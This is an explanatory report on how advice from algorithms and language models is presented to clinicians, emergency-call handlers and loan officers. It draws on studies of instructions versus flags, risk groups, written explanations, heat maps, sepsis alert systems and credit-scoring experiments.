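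One group decided without advice. The others got advice from a language model, which was either unbiased or trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was worded either as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the model's output was medical help, participants in the instruction groups saw a recommendation to call for it, and those in the flag groups saw no flag.

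| Odds ratio for calling the police | No advice | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American or white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Lay people: African-American or white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Lay people: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

An odds ratio of 1 means the man's race or religion made no difference. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they did so for about 40% of African-American men. Only the ratios for the biased instruction differ significantly from 1, and clinical training did not clearly reduce that instruction's effect.

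The clearest evidence is how often people followed the advice. When the biased model recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were 2.8 times as high. A flag from the same model had no detectable effect (odds ratio 0.87). The evidence on race alone is weaker, because the clinicians' odds ratios of 1.54 and 1.12 are imprecise and their confidence intervals overlap widely.

Flags also reduced reliance on the unbiased model. Its instructions multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.7, while its flags multiplied them by only 1.6. Its flags did not significantly affect lay people's decisions. Adam and colleagues tested whether decisions varied with race and religion, but not whether the decisions were right. Their results therefore support using flags to protect against a biased model, but can't show whether flags lead to better decisions when the model is unbiased.

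### Why overriding a recommendation feels costly

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, offer an explanation for why people might follow an instruction even if they don't trust the tool. In their mathematical model, a recommendation becomes a reference point, and a mistake feels worse if it comes from departing from the recommendation. This could be because people dislike losses more than they like equal gains, or because they expect to be held responsible. For example, a doctor who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may have to defend herself against a malpractice claim.

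The extra cost shifts the threshold for action. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, so that the right threshold is *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*), as before. Let *f* and *m* be the extra costs the doctor feels when she makes either mistake against the tool's recommendation. Her threshold for ordering a test becomes

- *F* ÷ (*F* + *M* + *m*) if the tool recommends the test;
- (*F* + *f*) ÷ (*F* + *f* + *M*) if the tool recommends against it.

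Suppose that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so a doctor should order a test when the risk is above 5%. Suppose also that either mistake feels twice as bad to her if she made it by going against the tool. Her threshold then falls to 2.6% when the tool recommends the test and rises to 9.5% when it recommends against it. If she puts the risk at 4%, having already taken the tool's output into account, she should not order the test, but she will if the tool recommended it. If she puts the risk at 7%, she should order the test, but she won't if the tool recommended against it. Her reliance on the tool has changed, although she trusts it as much as before.

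In the model, this pull can only make decisions worse if the doctor otherwise weighs errors as her hospital does. If the pull is strong and the tool has much less information than she does, she may do better with no advice. A bare score should therefore be better than an instruction when the person deciding has information the tool lacks, weighs errors properly and can turn a probability into a decision.

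A score can still have some influence on a doctor, who may read a high risk as a recommendation to test. McLaughlin and Spiess show that hiding scores close to the threshold can improve decisions, even though it removes information. Those scores are little help in choosing the better action, so the doctor loses little by relying on her own knowledge.

The emergency-call experiment partly fits this theory. The flag and the instruction conveyed the same yes-or-no output, so the instruction could have had a stronger effect because it was a recommendation. But the theory also assumes that people fully use the information they get, whereas lay people hardly responded to flags, even from the unbiased model. They may have paid less attention to a flag than to an instruction.

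### The case for telling doctors what to do

A bare score can also fail because people don't know what to do with it. In the blood-clot experiment, 24% of the clinicians who rated the calculator found its risks hard to translate into practice. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes a Dutch hospital that tried the same tool both ways. It predicted patients' risk of feeling sick or vomiting after surgery, so that anaesthetists could give preventive drugs.

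The first study randomly assigned 79 anaesthetists, who treated more than 12,000 patients, to see the predicted risk on screen during surgery or to work as usual. Those who saw the prediction gave more preventive drugs, but their patients were no less likely to be sick. In the second study, the screen also showed a recommended treatment for each level of risk, which largely followed international guidelines. Anaesthetists gave more drugs than before, and fewer patients were sick.

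The second study compared periods before and after the change, so something else may have contributed. Of its 42 anaesthetists, 34 had taken part in the first study and knew its results, which could have encouraged them to prescribe more. But the changes in treatment and sickness were large and varied with predicted risk, so the recommendation is a plausible cause.

Interviews and a survey of anaesthetists in the first study suggest why the number alone was not enough. They usually made this decision by intuition, using the number took effort in a busy operating theatre, and nausea was often not their main concern. On this last point, McLaughlin and Spiess allow that a recommendation that pulls doctors towards treatment may improve decisions if doctors give an outcome less weight than their hospital wants. The Dutch recommendation also added useful information by linking each level of risk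 to a treatment.

An instruction therefore suits a decision with a well-tested rule for what to do at each level of risk, especially if staff have little time. A number or a flag is safer when staff have information that the tool lacks, or when nobody has checked the tool for bias.

### What low, medium and high leave out

Developers often look for a middle way by sorting patients into risk groups. In *The use and drawbacks of risk-grouping in prediction models* (2020), Tan and Assel examine a score for the return of kidney cancer after surgery. It runs from 0 to 11 points, which its developers divided into three groups:

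| Group | Points | Average chance of recurrence within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–2 | 2.9% |
| Intermediate | 3–5 | 15.4% |
| High | 6 or more | 54.5% |

Within the intermediate group, the risk ranges from about 10% to 25%. A patient who would accept further treatment only if her risk were above 20% would refuse it if she were given the group average of 15.4%, although her own risk might be 25%. Patients also have different thresholds. Tan and Assel imagine one who fears cancer enough to want treatment at 5% and another who dislikes treatment enough to refuse it below 35%.

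Groups are still useful for tasks such as choosing patients for a clinical trial. But a clinician who sees only "intermediate" can't tell whether a patient is close to the boundary, and can't apply a threshold other than the developer's. The colour signals for chatbot advice described earlier have the same weakness, because orange covers a wide range of confidence. A display can avoid the problem by showing the number beside the group. In Parikh's experiment, the range and the comparison together did at least as well as the range alone.

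### Written reasons for a diagnosis

An explanation might help people decide when to follow a prediction. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. A control group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

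| Format | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group, in points (95% confidence interval) | Matched the model when it was right | Matched it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

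The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the explanation was also correct. Some of the matches would have occurred without the model.

The list did badly even though it offered alternatives. The model put the wrong diagnosis first in seven cases, and in three of them the right one was further down the list. Radiologists still usually gave the first diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of anything else.

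They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists catch errors. It may well do so compared with the list, but radiologists who saw only a diagnosis resisted wrong answers about equally well. The reasoning group outperformed them partly because it accepted right answers more often. It also received slightly better advice, with 16 correct diagnoses in 20 instead of 15.

When the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage. That comparison leaves out cases where the format may have mattered most, and the reasoning still had an advantage in another analysis that adjusted for the model's errors. The model alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including the group that used the best format.

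Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung conditions with explanations laid out as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The doctors trusted highlighted text most, decision trees took the least mental effort and flowcharts took the longest to use, but accuracy did not differ significantly between layouts. The doctors were right more than 95% of the time even with the less reliable version of the AI, so a better layout had little room to improve their accuracy.

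### Heat maps and a biased model

Developers often explain a prediction about an image with a heat map, which colours the parts of a scan that most influenced the model. Heat maps may add little when the model is accurate. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The improvement from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

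In a 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heat maps expose a faulty model. Malcom and Smith describe the study in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. Each was meant to see some cases without AI, some with a reasonably accurate model and some with a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

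| | Change from unassisted accuracy of 73%, in points |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 |
| Accurate model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

Heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and this could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). A moderate benefit remains possible, but even 7.2 points would not make up the full loss.

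Some of the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To see the fault, a clinician had to notice that the map highlighted bone, work out that the model was using bone density as a sign of age, and remember that old age is not enough to diagnose pneumonia. The written explanation "pneumonia, because the patient is over 80" would probably have made the mistake easier to catch. But a language model's written reasons don't always reflect how it reached its answer, so a biased model could give a plausible reason that doesn't mention age.

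## Sepsis warnings in hospitals: who receives them and what they show

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It is a leading cause of death in hospitals, and patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics and fluids early.

Early warning is attractive because software can recheck every patient's record every few minutes, which no doctor has time to do. But sepsis is hard to catch early because it takes many forms, affects few patients and often starts soon after they arrive. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found sepsis in 3.3% of 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, and 72% of those cases began within 12 hours.

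A sepsis warning interrupts people who are busy with something else, whereas a radiologist consults a tool when she opens a scan. A hospital therefore has to decide who receives the warning and what that person must do, as well as how to word it. The Epic Sepsis Model alerts clinicians directly, and TREWS prompts them to respond to each alert. With Sepsis Watch, nurses monitor the screen and call the doctors.

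### An alert at a threshold

Epic Systems makes the electronic records system that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets.

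In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 past stays at their own hospital, with a threshold of 6. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. The model flagged 843 of them and missed 1,709 (67%). It also flagged 6,128 stays without sepsis. In all but 183 of the 843 correctly flagged stays, the patient got antibiotics on time in ordinary care, so the model might have sped up treatment in one of every 38 stays it flagged.

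Researchers often measure the performance of such models by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The Epic model's AUC was 0.63. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's own figures were higher partly because the company had defined sepsis by billing codes. Those codes reflect cases that clinicians had already recognised.

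According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that Michigan had picked a low threshold and that a higher one would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases even at the low one.

A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients suggests that the model's predictions partly reflected suspicions doctors already had. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that some of the data the model used may enter the record too late to help. For example, a doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 53% when limited to data from before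 anyone ordered a blood culture.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the original. For the cases it caught, the median time between the model's flag and clinicians' first order for antibiotics or a relevant test ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the health systems, with the flag coming first.

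The new version is a real improvement, but many hospitals don't have it yet. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so one hospital can't safely copy another's setting. The new version also gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, which excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

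Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. Their test therefore can't show whether the model finds cases that clinicians miss, which are the cases where a warning would help most.

### How many patients to check for each real case

Even a fairly accurate model raises many false alarms when the disease is rare. The number of flagged patients per true case is

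1 + [(1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)] ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence).

Tuttle and colleagues tested the new version without local retraining, at a threshold of 25. It flagged 62% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and left 87.6% of those without sepsis unflagged (its specificity). The prevalence of sepsis was 3.3%. At these rates, a clinician would have to check about seven flagged patients to find one who develops sepsis (1 + (0.124 × 0.967) ÷ (0.62 × 0.033) ≈ 7).

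The table shows what this means for 1,000 patients, 33 of whom develop sepsis. The middle row uses the Boston figures. The other two rows are illustrations based on the assumption that scores follow bell curves of equal width in patients with and without sepsis. That assumption implies an AUC of 0.85, close to the 0.86 that Tuttle and colleagues measured.

| Threshold | Sepsis cases flagged | False alarms | Patients to check per true case |
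|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 26 | 259 | 11 |
| As tested | 20 | 120 | 7 |
| Higher | 13 | 42 | 4 |

The last column understates the downside of lowering the threshold. Moving from the middle row to the top one finds 6 more cases and adds 139 false alarms, or about 23 for each extra case. By the rule given earlier, that is worthwhile only if missing a case is more than 23 times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital might well think it is, since a missed case may be fatal and a false alarm may waste only a few minutes.

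But those few minutes add up, and staff change how they respond. If one alert in seven is real, about one clinician in five will see no true case in her first ten alerts. When a real one does come, she may have recognised the sepsis already. To her, the tool is either wrong or late, so she has little reason to open the next alert quickly. This is how alert fatigue develops, and false alarms therefore lead staff to ignore some true alerts later. *When the algorithm passes the test* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, although a clinician can read an alert and act on it without acknowledging it.

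The burden is heavier still if the software repeats alerts. The score changes every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many. When Tuttle and colleagues judged the model hour by hour instead of once per patient, they found 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours.

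Wong and colleagues recommend muting further alerts for a patient for some hours after the first. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute and found that patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, so the mute hides the later, correct one. The model's hour-by-hour AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. The simulation probably overstates the problem on real wards, because a nurse who has checked a patient after one alert may watch her more closely. But it shows that a hospital can't judge a muting rule by the number of alerts it removes.

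### Asking for an answer to every alert

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, prompts a clinician to open a page for each flagged patient and record whether she thinks the patient has sepsis. After feedback from clinicians, its developers changed the deployed version to send an alert only once the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. This reduces false alarms but gives clinicians somewhat less warning.

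*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports two years of results from five hospitals using TREWS, a sepsis warning system. TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and sent 31,591 alerts. Clinicians evaluated 89% of them, 73% within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. The system identified 82% of sepsis cases.

With 38% of alerts confirmed, a clinician checks between two and three patients for each confirmed case. That looks far better than the Epic figures, but the two aren't quite comparable because here the clinician who received the alert also decided whether it was right. If the alert persuaded some clinicians that a doubtful patient had sepsis, overreliance would make the tool look more accurate. Still, the response rate is strikingly high, and the recorded answers let a hospital see which alerts its staff reject and what happened to those patients.

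Roy Adams and colleagues reported in 2022 on 6,877 patients with sepsis at the five hospitals. They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert was still unconfirmed by then. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), or 18.7% lower in relative terms, after adjustment for differences between the patients. These figures imply that roughly 14% of patients died with prompt confirmation and 18% without it.

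The comparison supports the view that patients do better when someone responds quickly to a correct alert. It can't show how many lives TREWS saved, because TREWS flagged the patients in both groups, and measuring that would require a comparison with patients treated without the system. The researchers also did not randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that patients whose alerts were answered late may have had a small or overwhelmed care team, which could have harmed them regardless of the alert. Clinicians may also have been slow to confirm sepsis in patients with confusing symptoms, who are harder to treat. The researchers adjusted for what the records contained, but records rarely show how busy a ward was.

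Better-controlled evidence is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only 3 of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts measured what happened in real care. In one of the three, a randomized trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour of arrival with the alerts, compared with about 60% without them. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but not that it reduces deaths.

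*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies covering all kinds of sepsis alerts and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). Hospitals often introduce an alert together with other improvements to sepsis care, so the software may account for only part of the reduction.

### Nurses between the score and the doctor

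Duke University Hospital began running a system called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in 2018. Specialist nurses from the hospital's rapid response team, rather than busy doctors, received the scores on a dashboard of patients sorted by risk. When a patient looked worrying, the nurse called the emergency physician responsible and they discussed whether to start treatment.

Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied this arrangement in *Repairing Innovation* (2020) and found that the nurses did much more than pass on a score. The system gave no reasons for its predictions, so nurses read the patient's chart before calling so they could explain the concern in medical terms. They learned when to call and how to phrase their advice to a physician who was with the patient and might resent hearing it from someone elsewhere in the hospital. Nurses don't normally tell doctors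 whom to treat, so the calls took tact as well as clinical knowledge. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" because the nurses were dealing with the disruption the new tool had caused.

A hospital might pay for a nurse to review the alerts first because doctors then deal with fewer false alarms, and a call from a colleague who has read the chart is harder to ignore than an on-screen alert. In the Boston example, the model flags 140 patients in 1,000, of whom 20 have sepsis. If a nurse reviews all 140, correctly dismisses two-thirds of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 2 of the 20 real cases, she makes 58 calls, 18 of them about patients with sepsis. Doctors then deal with about three calls per true case instead of seven alerts.

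The false alarms remain. The nurse still checks 140 patients, and she can suffer from alert fatigue too. The design works only if the hospital gives her enough time and doctors take her calls seriously. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she has good epistemic access but limited causal power, since only the physician can order the treatment.

*When the algorithm passes the test* credits the better results of TREWS largely to clinicians' role in its design. The experience at Duke makes that plausible. But TREWS also differed from the Epic model in its data, definition of sepsis and hospital support, and no study has compared the three ways of delivering a warning with the same model.

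### What to show once treatment begins

After recognising sepsis, doctors must decide how much fluid to give, whether to add vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and when to remove excess fluid with diuretics. Guidelines leave much of this open. Several AI systems recommend a treatment for each patient, but *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) reports that no hospital had adopted any of them.

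Sivaraman and colleagues wanted to know what other kinds of information might help. They first followed six intensive-care teams on morning rounds and interviewed staff. Then they asked 25 fellows (qualified doctors in advanced specialist training) to think aloud while planning treatment for four complicated cases from real records. Each fellow had an AI display for three cases and none for the fourth. The study used seven displays, which drew on the records of the 100 most similar past patients.

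| What the display showed | Usual effect on the physician's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Features the patient shared with similar patients | None observed |
| Unusual features of the patient | A second look at conflicting signs |
| Very high or low risk score | More confidence in an existing plan |
| Middling risk score | A search for more information, such as a small trial dose of fluid |
| Risk under a chosen treatment | A choice between plans already in mind, or reassurance that either would do |
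| What peers did | Second thoughts about an unusual plan |
| Any mention of a treatment | Consideration of that treatment |
| Direct recommendation | Acceptance if it fitted the physician's own view, otherwise rejection or adaptation |

Merely mentioning a treatment had a surprisingly large effect in the case of a man in his seventies who may have had too much fluid in his body. Of the 19 physicians whose display mentioned diuretics, 12 considered them and 9 went on to give them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. This comparison group is small, but the result suggests that a display can influence a decision before it recommends anything.

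Information about peers also swayed physicians, who sometimes dropped a plan after learning that hardly anyone had done what they proposed. In the case of a woman in her eighties, every physician who saw that most clinicians had not given vasopressors chose fluids instead. The clinician who treated her had given neither, and used diuretics. Common practice can be wrong, and physicians cannot tell when it is from a display that shows only what peers did.

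The unusual features worked differently, because they gave physicians a question to investigate but no answer. One display flagged a patient's history of heart valve disease, a reason to be careful with fluids, although her latest heart scan showed no such disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag spent extra time on the contradiction. They decided that her heart could cope and she could have more fluid, the opposite of what the flag implied. None of the six physicians without AI gave her more than a litre, though the clinician who treated her had.

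Direct recommendations influenced physicians less than the instruction to call the police influenced participants in the emergency-call experiment. All six physicians who saw advice to wean the man in his seventies off his second vasopressor accepted it, but most physicians favoured that step whatever they saw. Many objected when the AI indicated that two patients with low blood pressure would do best with neither fluids nor vasopressors. One said that the patient's pressure would fall to a level "incompatible with life".

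They were probably right to object. The AI compared the outcomes of past patients who had received different treatments, but doctors tend to withhold these treatments from patients who are less ill, and those patients survive more often whether or not the decision was good. Matching patients on recorded features reduces this problem but can't remove it. The physicians still valued such comparisons as "true data", which is a reason for caution about the most popular kind of display.

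Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether any display led to better decisions. Physicians made only five or six decisions per case with each display, and having to explain their reasoning aloud may have made them think harder than they would on a ward. The study is better evidence of how doctors use information in their reasoning than of which display a hospital should buy.

It also shows how much a count of accepted and rejected advice can miss. When the AI recommended a second vasopressor for one patient, several physicians agreed that she might need it but first wanted to see how she responded to fluids. Sivaraman and other colleagues had called this negotiation in an earlier study of treatment advice, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), in which clinicians adopted some parts of a recommendation, rejected others or settled on something in between.

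The advice changed the physician's plan, and she will give the second drug a few hours later if the fluids fail. A hospital that logs only whether she ordered the drug would record an override. To detect the advice's effect, it would also need a record of her original plan and of what she did later.

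## Loan officers and credit scores

A lender's record of overrides is also incomplete, because the lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Experiments can provide some of the missing information.

### From a default probability to a decision

Credit models usually estimate how likely a borrower is to default or pay late. Staff may see that estimate as a percentage, a score, a risk band or a suggested amount to lend. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes software from Credit2B, a company that rates business borrowers. The software estimates the chance that a company will pay on time and converts it into a score from 0 to 100. Repayment counts as "remote" in the lowest of five bands and "almost certain" in the highest. The software also works out how much credit a borrower's purchases could justify and reduces that amount according to the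 score.

A lender can automate the decision by refusing everyone whose predicted risk of default is above a cut-off. It may then send applications in a "grey zone" close to the cut-off to a person. The ideal width of the grey zone depends on how much a reviewer can learn that isn't available to the model. The lender in the earlier example breaks even at a default risk of 10%. If a reviewer's information can at most double or halve the odds of default, an applicant with a predicted risk of 4% stays below 10% even after the worst news, and one with a predicted risk of 20% stays above it even after the best. A review can therefore change the decision only for predicted risks between about 5% and 18%. If the reviewer has no information beyond what the model has already used well, there is no reason to have a grey zone.

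In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, UK financial firms classed only 2% of their AI uses as fully autonomous, although 55% involved some automated decision-making. The survey covered all of finance and counted AI uses rather than decisions, so it doesn't show what share of loan applications a person reads.

### Lenders who got a slider

The professionals in Costello and colleagues' experiment gave trade credit, where a supplier delivers goods and lets the business customer pay later. The 428 suppliers had almost 500,000 customers between them. Credit2B screens showed their staff a suggested credit line. Staff could not change the suggestion itself, and many employers limited how far they could depart from it.

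On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider. It started at the model's suggestion, and staff could move it towards "conservative" or "aggressive" to reflect their expertise and private information. The adjusted figure appeared in the credit report that staff used to get a loan approved, so the slider made overrides easier to justify as well as to make. The other suppliers saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment.

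Among suppliers with the slider, the gap between the model's suggested credit line and the actual loan grew by about 18 percentage points more than in the other group. These suppliers shifted credit between customers, making many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, but did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more than in the other group, and fewer debts went to collection agencies. Customers' scores from an outside agency, Experian, rose by 2 to 3 points more on a 100-point scale.

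Almost all of this improvement came from privately held companies without social media accounts. For publicly traded companies, and for private ones with social media accounts, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it. Discretion seems to have helped where suppliers could have information that was unavailable to the model. For example, one supplier had recorded that a customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms".

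The slider made late payment worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. Costello and colleagues suggest that staff knowingly took more risk to win sales, which the model did not take into account. Experian's data show a much larger increase in orders for suppliers with the slider (68%). That figure is doubtful, because their total lending hardly changed and the order data are based partly on customers' projections. Still, an override that seems mistaken when judged by a model that predicts only late payment can be good for the business.

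The experiment compares more discretion with less, rather than people with a machine. Even before it began, loans in both groups differed from the model's suggestion by about half on average. The platform didn't save the slider settings, so the researchers had to infer overrides from the loans. They followed the loans for only two months and didn't register in advance which customer groups they would compare. Costello sat on the company's advisory board.

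### Committees that knew a score was coming

A score can also change how carefully people use information they already have. For *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2015) worked with BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small loans to small businesses. A loan officer visits the applicant and then presents the case to a committee made up of the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. If the committee can't decide, it refers the case to a regional manager or sends the officer back for more information. The committee in effect chooses which cases to treat as too uncertain to decide, and each referral takes up a better-paid manager's time.

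For four months at eight branches, a random draw at the start of each discussion determined whether and when the committee would see a credit score. Some committees got no score, some got it immediately, and others had to make a provisional decision first, knowing that the score would follow.

| | No score | Score first | Decision first, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 335 | 563 | 523 |
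| Committee reached a decision | 89% | 93% | 95% |
| Average discussion, in minutes | 4.7 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Loans in default within 12 months | 9.5% | 8.8% | 8.9% |

After adjustment for differences between applications, scores reduced the share of undecided cases by 4.6 percentage points, from a base of 11%. In the third group, about three-quarters of the increase in decided cases came before the committee had seen the score, and committees almost never changed their provisional decisions afterwards. The score was also calculated from information already in the file. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that it mainly gave committee members a stronger incentive to use what they knew, but they could not establish why. Members may have worked harder because colleagues would soon be able to check their judgement, or they may have felt safer deciding because they could later use the score to defend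 their decisions.

The evidence that the decisions got better is less clear. In the randomised comparison, the default rate fell by 1.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5.5 points to a rise of 2.3. A separate comparison with eight similar branches found that defaults fell by 1.2 points and returns rose by 1.5 points. The researchers did not choose those branches at random, and the fall in defaults was weakly significant.

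By the third month, committees reached a decision about as often without a score as with one. Paravisini and Schoar think committee members had learned to estimate the score from the file. The members may also have got used to deciding more cases themselves.

### Which cases to give to people

*Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, gives reason to doubt the usual argument for a grey zone, which is that people should handle the cases that are hardest for a model. Algorithmic underwriting, in which software assesses the application, produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than the human process. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, but much worse on risky and complex ones. The gap was also wider near thresholds where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

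This is compatible with the slider experiment, because a case can be hard in different ways. A small company without public accounts is hard for a model to assess, but its supplier can learn about it by taking its orders and talking to its staff. A complicated car loan may be hard for both the model and the underwriter if they work from the same form. Lenders should therefore refer cases to staff who can learn something new about them, rather than refer every case that looks difficult.

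A Chinese lender to small businesses relied on human experts from 2016 to 2020 and on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023, according to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a presentation of a study of the company. It then put loan officers back in charge, with recommendations from the AI. The study, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), finds that officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, which is hard to put into a database, such as a family's willingness to support the business. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. The company did not randomly assign soft information to loans, so officers may have recorded more of it for borrowers who were promising for other reasons.

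In *The Power of Disagreement*, another field experiment, Tian Lu of Arizona State University studied loan officers who received an algorithm's advice. The officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the advice critically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Similar encouragement in the meal-planning experiment made lay people reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. Loan officers may do better because they have other evidence to consult when they doubt the algorithm.

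### Six ways to show a default prediction

The most detailed comparison of ways to present a credit prediction used lay people. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had 732 US online workers estimate the default risk of 40 past loans each. Participants saw seven facts about each loan, such as the borrower's income and the interest rate, and answered in steps of 10%. The score for each answer was

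1 − (predicted risk − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. An answer of 30% therefore scores 0.91 if the borrower repays and 0.51 if she defaults.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| Application only | 0.757 |
| Model's prediction | 0.802 |
| Prediction already filled in as the answer | Not significantly different from 0.802 |
| Prediction after giving their own estimate | 0.813 |
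| Prediction with the factors behind it | Not significantly different from 0.802 |
| Prediction, then the loan's actual outcome after each answer | 0.779 |
| Model alone | 0.823 |

Asking people for their own estimates before showing them the model's prediction worked best, though the advantage was small. Even these initial estimates scored 0.799 on average, well above the estimates of people who never saw a prediction, and most of that improvement came right after the first loan. People had probably learned from the model that defaults were rarer than they thought. About 26% of the loans had defaulted, so someone who answered 30% for every loan would have scored about 0.806. That is higher than the score of people who simply saw the prediction, which suggests that much of their gain came from a better idea of the overall default rate rather than from telling good borrowers from bad.

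Feedback made people's predictions worse, which is surprising given Berger and colleagues' argument that people need feedback to learn when to distrust an AI. This is seemingly because each loan has only two outcomes. After seeing the first result, participants became 2.8 times as likely to predict a risk of 0%. But a borrower with a 30% risk of default will usually repay, which doesn't show that the 30% prediction was wrong. Feedback on probabilities would be more useful in batches, such as how many of the last 50 borrowers with a predicted risk of 30% defaulted.

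Participants in every group were poor at judging both their own accuracy and the model's. Those who were more confident did not make better predictions, and in two groups they made worse ones. Participants' ratings of the model's accuracy were either unrelated to its actual accuracy or higher when it was less accurate. Only participants who saw the factors behind a prediction relied on it more when it was more accurate. In a parallel experiment about bail, the same kind of explanation had the opposite effect.

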